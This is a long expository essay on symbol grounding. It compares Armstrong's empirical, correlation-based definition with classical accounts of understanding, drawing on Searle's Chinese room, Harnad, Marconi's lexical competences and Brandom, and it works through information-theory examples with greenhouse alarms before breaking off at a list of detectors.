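# Empirical and classical definitions of symbol grounding, and whether reliable tracking implies understanding

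## Two definitions of a grounded symbol

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and its referent, which is the object, property or quantity it stands for. A symbol can be a word, a reading on a dial, or a variable inside a program or a brain. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the connection consists of. Many hold that a symbol is grounded when its user understands what it means. Others require only that the symbol keep matching its referent as circumstances change. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compared these ideas in October 2021 and claimed that sufficiently robust matching implies understanding, but that understanding does not imply matching.

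### The thermometer and the meteorologist

In Armstrong's example, a digital thermometer lies in a room, and a meteorologist with a full set of instruments is determined to find out how warm the room is. In ordinary conditions, the true temperature, the temperature on the display and the temperature the meteorologist settles on all agree. If the room is at 20 degrees, the display shows 20, and the meteorologist, who may simply have looked at the display, says 20. Nobody could tell from those numbers that only the meteorologist knows what temperature is.

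If the thermometer is left in sunlight, it absorbs radiation and its reading climbs, though the air is no warmer. If it is put in a fridge, its reading no longer represents the temperature of the room. If it loses power, its display may start flashing 99.99. The thermometer cannot correct any of these errors. The meteorologist can move it into the shade, repair it, subtract a few degrees from its reading, or ignore it and estimate the temperature another way, and their judgment stays close to 20 degrees throughout.

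The environment set is the range of situations in which someone judges whether a symbol matches its referent. A symbol tracks its referent over that set if its value stays matched to the referent's value across the set. If the set contains only calm, shaded rooms and working batteries, the display tracks the temperature as well as the meteorologist does. If it also includes the sunny windowsill and the fridge, only the meteorologist's verdict still tracks the temperature. We can therefore say whether the thermometer tracks temperature only after specifying the environment set.

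Empirical grounding is Armstrong's own notion. An agent's symbol has it when the symbol is "reliable enough, across a wide variety of environments", for an observer to use it as evidence about the referent. Classical grounding is his gloss on what other writers usually mean: "This agent understands what this symbol means and refers to." The meteorologist's symbol for temperature is grounded in both senses, and the thermometer's display in neither. He argues that a symbol can have classical grounding without empirical grounding, because a person can understand temperature and not bother to get it right, as the same meteorologist might when off duty.

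Strictly, the meteorologist's symbol is a variable somewhere in their head, which may be hard to find. Armstrong uses their spoken or written estimate as a proxy for it, provided they have no motive to lie and can put the estimate into words. He suggests that an observer might be able to inspect an AI system's internal variable directly.

The empirical definition also depends on an observer, who has to decide what counts as "reliable enough". Suppose a colleague whom the meteorologist respects lies to them about some heat-related phenomenon, and the meteorologist "corrects" a good estimate to a bad one. One observer will say that anyone who really understood temperature would have seen through the lie. Another will say that the meteorologist understood temperature but misjudged the colleague. Armstrong treats the choice between these views as, to some extent, a judgement call. This is a weakness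 in a definition whose main appeal is that it is empirical, but a modest one, because the two observers still agree on which situation produced the error.

### Grounded to what?

Armstrong thinks the common question of whether a machine's symbols are grounded is incomplete, and that an observer needs to ask whether a given symbol is grounded to a given referent. One speaker may use "bank" for a building and another for an institution, while a third, speaking French, says "banque". An observer can work out what each speaker uses their word for even if the words have no inherent meaning.

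*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020) had already changed the question about an agent A to "What are the symbols of A grounded as, and in what contexts?" In its example, two people each have an estimate of how many people are in a certain room, and each of them is sometimes inside it. Each should trust the other's estimate when the other is in the room and they are not, while allowing for anything that might mislead the other, such as a convincing humanoid robot in bad light. Entering or leaving the room changes how far others can rely on a person's symbol for "number of people in the room", but nobody would say that the symbol gains or loses its meaning.

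A symbol can also be grounded to one thing and badly grounded to another, so whether it is grounded depends on which referent is meant. For example, someone who watches the television forecast every evening may form a picture of tomorrow's weather that closely matches the forecaster's opinion. If the forecaster is poor, the same picture will match the actual weather badly.

### The dispute over thermostats

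The thermometer in Armstrong's example derives from a thermostat discussed by the computer scientist John McCarthy in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). McCarthy held that crediting a machine with beliefs is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. The thermostat, his simplest case, turns the heating off one degree above the set temperature and on one degree below. He allowed it only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

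He conceded that nobody needs this vocabulary to study a thermostat, and that he was defending it "partly as a provocation". But he used it himself when the upstairs of his house overheated. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. The cause was a stuck valve, and both thermostats were working properly. On his account, a thermostat may believe that the room is too cold, but we need not say that it understands the concept of "too cold".

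In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and rejected it. He wrote that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature much as they say an automatic door knows when to open. They are speaking metaphorically, extending their own purposes to their tools. Real beliefs, in his view, have content and conditions under which they are satisfied, and they can be strong or weak, anxious or secure. If the thermostat had beliefs in that sense, so would most of the other machines in the room, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. Searle acknowledged that he was asserting the point without argument. He took it as one of the starting facts for the study of the mind that people have beliefs and thermostats do not.

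In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that Searle had misread him. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so best expresses what somebody knows about it. A light switch need not qualify, but a thermostat sometimes does. For example, a child who is told that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace, will know what to expect. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if sets never had more than one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

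Searle and McCarthy had different ideas of what a belief is, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes both in *True Believers*. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is an objective internal fact that outsiders can often guess very reliably. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, in that whether someone has it is partly a matter of interpretation. Searle holds the first view, since he insists that the line between the mental and the non-mental cannot lie in the eye of the beholder. McCarthy leans toward the second. Armstrong's two definitions divide in the same way, since classical grounding is a fact about the agent and empirical grounding is partly a fact about what an observer can do with the agent's states. His claim that one implies the other would therefore link the two views.

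In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), Armstrong wrote that when Searle denies that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature, "what is actually happening" is that its internal variables correlate poorly with temperature in general environments. He based this on how such arguments tend to go. Someone claims that a state stands for temperature and points to conditions in which the two agree. An opponent points to other conditions in which they differ and concludes that the system never really understood. The opponent has shown a lack of understanding by identifying an error, which is something one can look for.

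This is wrong as an account of Searle. His case against the thermostat does not mention its errors, and a thermostat that stayed accurate next to a candle would not have changed his mind. It is better as a proposal for what to argue about instead. Much of the writing on grounding rests on appeals to intuition and unfalsifiable claims, as Johnston and Williams complain in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*. But two people with opposed intuitions could quickly settle which situations a thermostat's state matches the temperature in by testing it with a candle. McCarthy used the candle example to explain the thermostat to a child, and Armstrong uses it to argue that the thermostat does not represent temperature very well.

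The proposal cannot by itself show that the old question has gone away. None of the three writers credits the thermostat with understanding, but they would disagree about a better one. McCarthy imagined a heating system that knew a good deal about the thermal state of the house and its own condition, and that noticed when its actions failed and adapted. Each such improvement widens the set of environments in which the system's states are reliable. Armstrong would count this as progress towards grounding and, with enough of it, would start to credit the system with understanding, while Searle would still see only a better thermostat, without understanding.

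### Three things "implies" could mean

Whether Armstrong is right depends on how strongly "implies" is meant. The word could mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes the claim on one reading may not refute it on another.

On the *entailment reading*, the definitions alone guarantee the result, as the definition of a bachelor guarantees that he is unmarried. One coherent story, however far-fetched, in which a symbol tracks widely and nobody understands it would refute this. Armstrong himself supplies something close to one in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, where he imagines an agent who feels fear and disgust together when cold and at no other time. An observer treats the two feelings as a single state, labels it "cold", and uses it correctly to predict the temperature. The observer would judge the agent's symbol for cold to be well grounded, yet the agent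 may have no such symbol, and it is hard to see how the agent could understand a symbol that exists only in somebody else's description. A defender could insist that the definition covers only symbols the agent really has, but then the observer would have to know the agent's internal workings before applying it, and the empirical notion was attractive because observers didn't need that knowledge.

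One reader commenting on *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* made a related complaint, that starting from variables assumes the gap between symbol and meaning has already closed. The reader argued that a person knows what a cup is from using cups, before having any word for one. This may be mistaken as psychology, but someone can accept every correlation Armstrong describes and still raise the objection without contradicting themselves. They could not do so if the definitions settled the matter.

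On the *impossibility reading*, the definitions allow for wide tracking without understanding, but no system could actually achieve it. The argument is that any system that copes with sunlight, fridges, dead batteries and whatever else an opponent thinks of must be using a causal model, a representation of which things affect which, and that to have a causal model of temperature is to understand temperature. A critic could challenge either step: perhaps a system could track widely by some other means, or perhaps it could have the model and still not understand. In either case, the critic has to describe a system that could exist, not just one that can be imagined.

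The *evidential reading* asks for less again. Wide tracking is a good sign of understanding, so that an observer who sees it should become a good deal more confident that understanding is present. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds of understanding after seeing wide tracking = odds before × (chance of wide tracking with understanding ÷ chance of wide tracking without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts at even odds that a system understands, and thinks wide tracking is fifty times more likely in a system that understands than in one that doesn't. Seeing wide tracking then raises the odds to 50 to 1, or about 98 per cent. A single system that tracks without understanding would barely change this estimate, and neither would a meteorologist who understands the weather but doesn't bother to track it. The estimate would fall if systems that track without understanding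 were common, because the ratio depends on which systems the observer is likely to meet. The ratio is probably very high among people and household thermometers.

Searle accepts something close to the evidential reading but rejects the entailment reading, which shows how much the two differ. He agrees that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from a human's, it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to suppose that its states were really about things, as long as we knew nothing more. He would withdraw that supposition if he learned that a man inside was producing the behaviour by following rules for symbols he could not read. To the objection that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour, he replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know that they have them.

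Armstrong's wording is mostly evidential. If an entity uses a symbol reliably enough for him to know that it tracks the real thing, he writes, "I can generally assume they understand what they're talking about." "Generally" allows for exceptions, which an entailment would not, and "assume" suggests good evidence rather than proof. He makes a stronger claim about the meteorologist, whose ability to keep the estimate right through complicated interference "demonstrates" an understanding of how temperature works and how it connects with the rest of the world. That claim requires either the impossibility reading or an evidential ratio so high that the difference hardly matters. The example can't settle which, because everyone already credits a meteorologist with understanding.

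## What it means to understand a symbol

Anyone who applies the classical definition needs to know what understanding is. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is a useful test case because the person in the room gives all the right answers but, if Searle is right, understands none of them.

### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds that it is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate it will infer that he did not. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI claimed that such a program literally understands the story and that its workings explain how people understand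 stories.

Searle imagines carrying out the program himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room, where he receives three batches of Chinese writing. He also receives rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another, purely by their shapes, and for handing back certain shapes in response to the third batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the rules a program and the shapes he hands back answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

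The same people also give him stories and questions in English. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English stories. When he answers in Chinese, he has everything a program could give a computer, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English better than French and French better than German, but he insists that the computer doesn't understand the stories at all.

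In his terms, a program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no semantics, or meaning. The symbols mean something only because the people who write the program and read its output interpret them. This is derived meaning, the kind that words on a page have.

Searle says in a note that understanding involves both having certain mental states and those states being true or successful, and that he is concerned only with having them. The Chinese room tests whether right answers are enough for understanding, and leaves open whether someone who understands must get the answers right.

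### The systems reply

Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands the story. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head, and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand any Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

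That conclusion needs another premise, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A car has round wheels without being round. Likewise, a subsystem in the man could understand Chinese even though the man, when asked in English, truthfully says that he doesn't. Searle considers this possibility and replies that the man's English and Chinese subsystems would be nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

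Searle adds that the only reason to believe in a Chinese subsystem with understanding is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. By the same reasoning, he argues, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is weak because stomachs don't answer questions, though Searle would say that calling the Chinese symbols "answers" is already an outsider's interpretation. He is right that a supporter of the systems reply needs some reason, other than the output, for thinking that the system understands.

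### The robot reply

Searle says the English and Chinese subsystems differ in that only the English one connects a word with hamburgers. Researchers at Yale proposed to supply the missing connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. They said such a robot would have genuine understanding.

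Searle first observes that this reply is a partial concession. If a system needs causal relations with the outside world in order to understand, then understanding is not just a matter of handling symbols by their shape. But he denies that adding such relations produces understanding. He imagines that his room is now inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this. He still matches shapes with shapes and understands nothing except the rules. He concludes that the robot has no mental states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

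This part of Searle's paper bears most directly on Armstrong's claim, because the robot's symbols are correlated with the world. The symbol for a hamburger arrives when a hamburger is in front of the camera. The engineers could make this correlation as reliable as they liked, so that the symbol also arrived for half-eaten hamburgers and hamburgers in bad light, but not for plastic ones in a shop window. The man inside would still have no idea what the symbol meant. If Searle is right about the robot, its symbols could have any amount of empirical grounding without having any classical grounding.

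However, Searle has shown that the man doesn't understand, and it is harder to infer from this that the robot doesn't understand than it was to infer the same about the original room. In the room, the man could memorise the rulebook and so become the whole system, but he can't memorise a camera, so part of the robot always stays outside him. If he also took over the camera's job, looking at the hamburger himself and then handing out the symbol for it, he would soon work out what the symbol meant. In Searle's version he remains ignorant because the camera turns everything into Chinese before it reaches him.

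Searle's defenders can answer that the man would learn the word so quickly only because he already knows what hamburgers are, and that a camera and a rulebook have no such knowledge. That may be true, but it assumes what the thought experiment was supposed to show. The robot version leaves open whether the system understands, whereas the original room, which contained only symbols and rules, arguably didn't.

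Another proposal was to have the program simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the simulated nerves with water pipes, and has the man open and close the valves according to the rules until the right answers come out. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as machines. Martians might think with brains made of something else, and he considers whether they do an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. But he denies that anything could think simply because it runs the right program.

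### Harnad's dictionary and the zebra

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, agrees with Searle that programs alone do not understand, and asks what a brain has that a program lacks. He posed the question in 1990 using a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from it looks up one string of characters, finds only more strings, and never learns what any of them means. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it, since cryptologists sometimes decipher ancient scripts using their own language and guesses about what ancient people were likely to write. But nobody could learn a first language from such a dictionary. Harnad thought that adding everything else ever written in Chinese wouldn't help, an argument he has since applied to language models.

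Meaning is intrinsic to a system when it does not depend on anybody interpreting the system. Harnad contrasts the words in a person's head, which have intrinsic meaning, with the numerals in a desk calculator, which mean no more to the calculator than numerals on paper mean to the paper. People supply the interpretation, and the calculator is useful because they can consistently read its numerals as numbers.

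His solution has three layers. The bottom layer consists of iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. A system can tell two horses apart, or judge how alike they are, by laying one copy over another and registering how far they differ. It can't tell from the copies alone which animals are horses, because there are too many copies, and the shapes of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys.

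The middle layer consists of categorical representations, which are copies filtered down to the features that reliably distinguish a category's members from anything they might be confused with. A few may be innate, but a system has to learn most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do so from examples, with feedback about the correct names. The top layer consists of symbols. The simplest are names for these categories, and a system can combine these names into descriptions.

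Suppose that someone has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight. The words "horse" and "stripes" are each connected to a working detector. A friend then explains that a zebra is a horse with stripes, or in Harnad's notation:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

This person has never seen a zebra and has no detector for zebras. But on a first visit to the zoo, the horse detector and the stripes detector both respond to the same animal, so the person can call it a zebra. The new word gets its grounding from the two old ones. In the Chinese dictionary, the same definition would only lead to two more strings of characters. Harnad thought that a system with enough directly grounded words, and a few logical ones such as "not" and "all", could build the rest of a language this way.

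A categorical representation is therefore a reliable detector, and its environment set consists of whatever the system might confuse with the real thing. The classical tradition already contains a tracking condition, although Searle's version of the tradition doesn't. Harnad also accepted that detectors stay provisional. For example, someone who has learned to recognise gold by its shiny yellow look will need to find new features after encountering fool's gold.

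But he requires more than tracking. The symbols must belong to a system with rules for combining them, and the system must pick out their referents without relying on an interpreter. A thermometer responds to warmth without an interpreter, but the numeral on its display is part of a number system only to the people who read it.

He also distinguishes a word's referent from its meaning. When he was writing in 2003, "Tony Blair", "the UK's current prime minister" and "Cheri Blair's husband" had the same referent but different meanings. A detector that always picked out Blair would have fit all three expressions equally well, so its accuracy in the actual circumstances of 2003 would not have shown which of the three meanings a symbol had. To tell the first two apart, an observer would have to consider situations in which somebody else was prime minister.

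Harnad has become more doubtful that grounding is enough for meaning. In 1990 he held that if a system could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols referred to, their meanings would be intrinsic to the system, though he admitted that this did not guarantee subjective meaning. By 2003 his test was whether a robot could live among people for a lifetime without their being able to tell it from a human. He called grounding necessary for meaning but answered "Not necessarily" when he considered whether it was sufficient, because the robot might not be conscious.

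### Applying a word and reasoning with it

Both Searle and Harnad rely on the reader to recognise understanding in their examples. We can try to say what it consists of by looking at what people who understand a word can do. In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, the philosopher Diego Marconi (1995) divides the ability to use words into two competences. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to the right things in the world, for example by calling cats "cats" and cows "cows", or by fetching the hammer rather than the pliers when asked for the hammer. Inferential competence is the ability to connect words with other words, for example by knowing that cats are animals, or that "mirror" fits the description of a polished surface that forms images by reflection.

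Most people have both for most ordinary words, but they can have much more of one than the other. *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing* (Marconi, Manenti and colleagues, 2012) gives the examples of a person who is extremely good at telling primroses from other flowers but knows nothing else about them, and a bookish scientist who knows everything about a rare tropical flower but would have trouble recognising one.

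Brain damage can separate referential and inferential competence more sharply. Marconi and colleagues collected cases from the neurological literature of patients who had lost much of one competence and kept the other. They classed naming a picture and matching a word to a picture as referential tasks, and naming something from its definition and matching a word to another word as inferential tasks.

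A patient known as JB could name only 45.5 per cent of the things he was shown. When he had to match a word to one of several similar pictures, he was right 70 per cent of the time, but he made no mistakes when the pictures were dissimilar. He also made no mistakes matching words to definitions or to other words. Several other patients show the same pattern, which is typical of optic aphasia, a condition in which people have trouble naming what they see.

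The opposite pattern is much rarer. ORL, a patient with a tumour in the left frontal lobe, named 95 to 100 per cent of objects and pictures correctly but scored only 12 per cent on a word association task. However, her referential competence was not intact, since she matched spoken words to pictures correctly only 66 per cent of the time when choosing from four pictures. A clearer case is a patient with Alzheimer's disease who named every picture correctly and scored 98.33 per cent in matching words to pictures. On two tests of finding a word from its definition, this patient scored 79 and 67 per cent, compared with 98 to 99 and 87 to 97 per cent for healthy people.

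The researchers who described the Alzheimer's patient suggested that the patient named things through a surviving direct route from vision to vocabulary, no longer using knowledge of meanings. If so, part of a human brain can, like a well-trained detector, produce the right word for what is in view without drawing on what the word means. This is the closest the patient evidence comes to tracking without understanding, but it isn't very close, because someone who can find the right word for most definitions still understands a good deal. JB's case is also ambiguous, since he may have kept all his knowledge of what things are and lost only the ability to reach it by sight.

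Marconi and colleagues then scanned healthy people's brains during both kinds of task. All the tasks activated a large common network. The inferential tasks also engaged areas in the left temporal lobe, and the referential tasks engaged the right fusiform gyrus, which they associate with processing objects non-verbally. These differences are compatible with the patient evidence, but one would not expect such a large shared network if the tasks relied only on two separate faculties.

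Each competence may itself have parts. One patient, DT, named nine out of ten pictures correctly when he saw them one at a time. Shown two pictures and asked to point to the one that matched a word, he named both and pointed at random. Another patient, KR, had great difficulty naming animals but matched words to pictures perfectly. Calzavarini (2019), in *Inferential and Referential Lexical Competence*, concludes that each competence consists of several connected systems. It is therefore risky to assume that someone who names things reliably can even point to the same things on request.

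### Giving and asking for reasons

Marconi treats the competences as two sides of knowing a word, which people can have in different proportions. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and his follower Robert Brandom hold that someone who cannot reason with a word does not understand it at all, however reliably they apply it. Brandom's example, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes the same noise in the same circumstances as a person who reports that something is red. Both have what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning that they dependably respond to different things in different ways. A piece of iron has one too, since it rusts in some environments and not in others.

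The parrot, however, does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". A person who says "That's red" makes a claim and thereby takes on a commitment. Others can ask for reasons, use the claim as a reason for something else, or point out that it conflicts with another of the speaker's claims. On this view, understanding the word means knowing how to take part in this practice, which Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. Brandom asks for more than Marconi's inferential competence, because a speaker must answer for a claim as well as draw the right conclusions from it.

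In his lectures *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) adds the example of a wand with a light on its handle that comes on when the wand points at something "grivey". By experiment, its owner discovers that cats and doorknobs are grivey but dogs and window shades are not. The owner can now apply the word without ever making a mistake, yet has no idea what it means, because nothing follows from something being grivey. The same is true of someone who finds boxes in an attic with red, yellow and green stickers, until the owner of the boxes explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later.

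Brandom adds in a footnote that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is present, because the two events are reliably correlated, just as we could from a photocell tuned to the right frequencies. This is almost exactly Armstrong's empirical grounding, and Brandom uses it to argue that the parrot has *not* described anything. When a person reports that a traffic light is red, listeners can use what the person said as a premise, not only the fact that the person said it.

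If Brandom is right about the wand, its owner's word tracks perfectly although the owner does not understand it, which refutes the entailment reading of Armstrong's claim. The example is only weak evidence against the impossibility reading, because Brandom doesn't explain how the wand works. The parrot example is open to a similar doubt. Brandom simply supposes that the parrot says "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a person would, but people adjust their reports of colour when circumstances are unusual, so the parrot would have to do the same.

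Sellars described such an adjustment in his story of John, who works in a tie shop and judges colours reliably in daylight. When the shop installs electric lighting, John calls some ties green, then takes them outside and finds that they are blue. He learns not to trust his first impression under the lights and to say only that a tie "looks green". He makes this correction using what he knows about lighting, whether ties change colour, and what other people say they see. The meteorologist does much the same with a thermometer in the sun. A parrot that kept up with John through such changes would need some substitute for that knowledge, which would make it very different from the parrot Brandom asks us to imagine.

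Brandom holds that inference can't replace contact with the world, because reasoning would be empty if people didn't apply some words directly to what they perceive. But not every word has to be applied this way. Scientists understand "gene" and "quark", though they apply both only by inference. Critics of the inferential approach find it most convincing for words such as "and" and "if", which people use mainly for reasoning, and much less convincing for "bird" or "xylophone". The approach also implies that creatures without language don't grasp concepts, since for Sellars grasping a concept means mastering the use of a word. Brandom doesn't mind others calling a parrot's or an infant's labels concepts, as long as they don't also treat the labels as descriptions.

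### Conscious grasp

Searle, by contrast, finds it natural to credit dogs and monkeys with mental states. He says that their behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and that they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. He doesn't ask whether a dog can justify its claims, and he wouldn't credit a robot with understanding just because it could justify its own.

Harnad points out that Searle's argument relies on an appeal to consciousness. Searle knows that he understands English but not Chinese because he is conscious of what English words mean, while the Chinese symbols mean nothing to him. Without this appeal, someone could say that he does understand Chinese in the room and is simply unaware of it. Harnad thinks that Searle is entitled to the appeal. If so, the understanding that the Chinese room shows to be missing is conscious understanding, and someone who thinks that understanding can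 be unconscious has much less reason to accept Searle's conclusion.

John Campbell defends a related view in an exchange with Harnad that includes *Unfelt Grounding*. He considers people who have never experienced colours but whose perceptual systems unconsciously let them apply colour words correctly to the things around them. Campbell says that these people don't know what they are talking about. Their words track colours, and they may even reason perfectly well with them, but he regards what they say as empty talk. In the same exchange, Harnad says that grounding is not sufficient for meaning and that what is missing is feeling. In his view, to mean that the cat is on the mat, one must be in a state that it feels like something to be in.

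On this account, Armstrong's claim becomes impossible to test. Harnad believes that any robot able to do everything a person can do would have feelings, which would make the claim true for that robot. But he thinks nobody could find out, because a robot without feelings would behave exactly the same way. He doubts that consciousness could have any independent function, and if it has none, no amount of success at tracking could require it. Someone who shares his view can say only that whatever machinery produces such success might also produce feeling, as it apparently does in people.

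### What each account adds to tracking

The four accounts differ on whether Searle's robot understands its symbols. It would have referential competence by the tests neurologists give their patients, because it can name what is in front of its camera and fetch what people ask for. It would have inferential competence too, since even Schank's program could work out that the man in the story didn't eat the burned hamburger. Whether it could give and ask for reasons depends on whether it can commit itself to a claim and answer for it, or only produce the sentences a committed speaker would. Brandom does not make consciousness a condition of this, so for him the fact that the man inside understands nothing wouldn't settle the question, though for Searle it does.

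| Account of understanding | What it requires beyond tracking | A case that tracks but falls short | How an observer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential competence (Marconi and colleagues) | Using the word in both directions: naming a thing on seeing it, and picking the thing out on hearing the word | A thermometer, which can display a temperature but cannot find something that warm on request | Naming and pointing tasks |
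| Inferential competence (Marconi and colleagues) | Connecting the word with other words and drawing the right conclusions from sentences that contain it | The owner of the "grivey" wand | Definitions, synonyms, and questions whose answers nobody has stated |
| Giving and asking for reasons (Brandom) | Drawing conclusions and also taking responsibility for claims, by defending them when challenged or withdrawing them | The parrot that says "That's red" | Challenging the speaker's claims, though observers may disagree about what counts as a commitment |
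| Conscious grasp (Searle, later Harnad) | Being conscious of what the symbol means | Searle's robot, in his view, or a robot that behaves like a person but feels nothing | No test, according to Harnad |

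## Grounding measured as correlation across environments

Armstrong's empirical definition does not mention understanding, so an observer can apply it without choosing among these four accounts. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* defines a variable X inside an agent as a symbol for a variable x in a set of environments E if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E. Armstrong suggests measuring "well" by high mutual information between X and x, or by low conditional entropy of x given X.

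In 2019 he replaced the thermostat example with a greenhouse. People are not very sensitive to temperature but are very good at noticing other people, so x became whether a human is in a certain greenhouse that starts out empty.

### Counting bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about x before seeing any evidence. To calculate it, the observer multiplies the probability p of each possible value by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

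H(x) = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the observer thinks the greenhouse is as likely to be empty as not, 0.47 bits if the observer is 90 per cent sure that it is empty, and zero if the observer is certain.

Conditional entropy, H(x|X), is the uncertainty that remains on average after the observer has seen X. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing X has reduced the uncertainty:

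I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

Suppose an intruder is in the greenhouse half the time, so H(x) is 1 bit, and an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not anyone is there. When the alarm rings, the chance of an intruder is 0.99, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or 0.08 bits. The same uncertainty remains when the alarm is silent, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

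Suppose that half the intruders climb in through a window, which doesn't trigger the alarm, and that wind sets it off on 10 per cent of the nights when nobody is there. Out of 100 nights, 50 have an intruder, and the alarm rings on 25 of them. It also rings on 5 of the 50 empty nights. An observer who hears it should put the chance of an intruder at 25 in 30, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. An observer who hears nothing should put it at 25 in 70, which leaves 0.94 bits. The average is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.85 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.15 bits. The alarm still agrees with the truth on 70 nights out of 100, compared with 50 on average for a coin toss.

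Armstrong's two measures, conditional entropy and mutual information, can disagree. If intruders come only one night in a thousand, the observer starts with just 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether one will come. An alarm with a dead battery doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Its conditional entropy is still low enough to pass the first test, but it fails the second because its mutual information with x is zero. Mutual information is the better measure here, because a dead alarm doesn't track intruders.

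But mutual information also depends on how common intruders are. The 99 per cent alarm removes 92 per cent of the observer's uncertainty when intruders come on half of all nights. When they come one night in a thousand, the same alarm removes only 56 per cent, because ten out of every eleven rings are false. A score therefore describes an alarm together with a set of environments and their probabilities.

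### What the score ignores

An alarm that always rings when the greenhouse is empty and never rings when someone is inside scores a full bit, because an observer who knows it is inverted can predict x perfectly. A thermometer that showed 7 at 20 degrees and 33 at 21 would lose no information, as long as every temperature had its own number. This seems right for symbols, since it doesn't matter which mark or sound people use for a thing.

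Suppose an alarm works normally in half the environments and is inverted in the other half, where it rings only when there is no intruder. Within each half it scores 1 bit. If the observer pools the two halves, a ring is equally common with and without an intruder, so the alarm scores 0. An observer who knew which half they were in could recover the full bit by reading the alarm differently in each, but some of the information would then come from the observer rather than the alarm. The definition therefore needs a single reading of the symbol that holds across all of E, and the observer has to calculate mutual information over the pooled set.

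One could cheat by writing a very long "single" reading with a separate instruction for every environment. Armstrong's example of a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, suggests how to rule this out. The encyclopaedia is useless until somebody finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which makes the whole book readable. A book of random characters could hold as many bits, but any key that turned it into facts about the world would have to contain those facts, so it would be enormous. By the same standard, a reading of the alarm should be short compared with what the observer learns by using it.

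An average can also hide where the errors fall. An alarm that is perfect in 99 per cent of environments and inverted in the other 1 per cent scores 0.92 bits, the same as an alarm that errs at random 1 per cent of the time. A burglar who understands both alarms can get past the first every time by creating the conditions that invert it, but can get past the second only by luck. The thermometer in the sun is like the first alarm, because its errors occur under particular conditions. Anyone arguing from tracking to understanding should therefore look at which environments produce the errors as well as at the overall score.

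Finally, mutual information is symmetric. The intruder carries as much information about the alarm as the alarm does about the intruder, but nobody would call the intruder a symbol for the alarm. The observer has to decide which variable is the symbol. The alarm may also correlate with several possible referents at once.

### Five detectors

Armstrong compares five detectors for the greenhouse. The first is an alarm that goes off when opening the door breaks an electric circuit. The second is a heat camera that reacts to anything of roughly human size and temperature. The third is a guard who looks in from time to time. The fourth is a resourceful person with plenty of time and money whose only job is to watch for intruders, and the fifth is a superintelligent robot with the same job.

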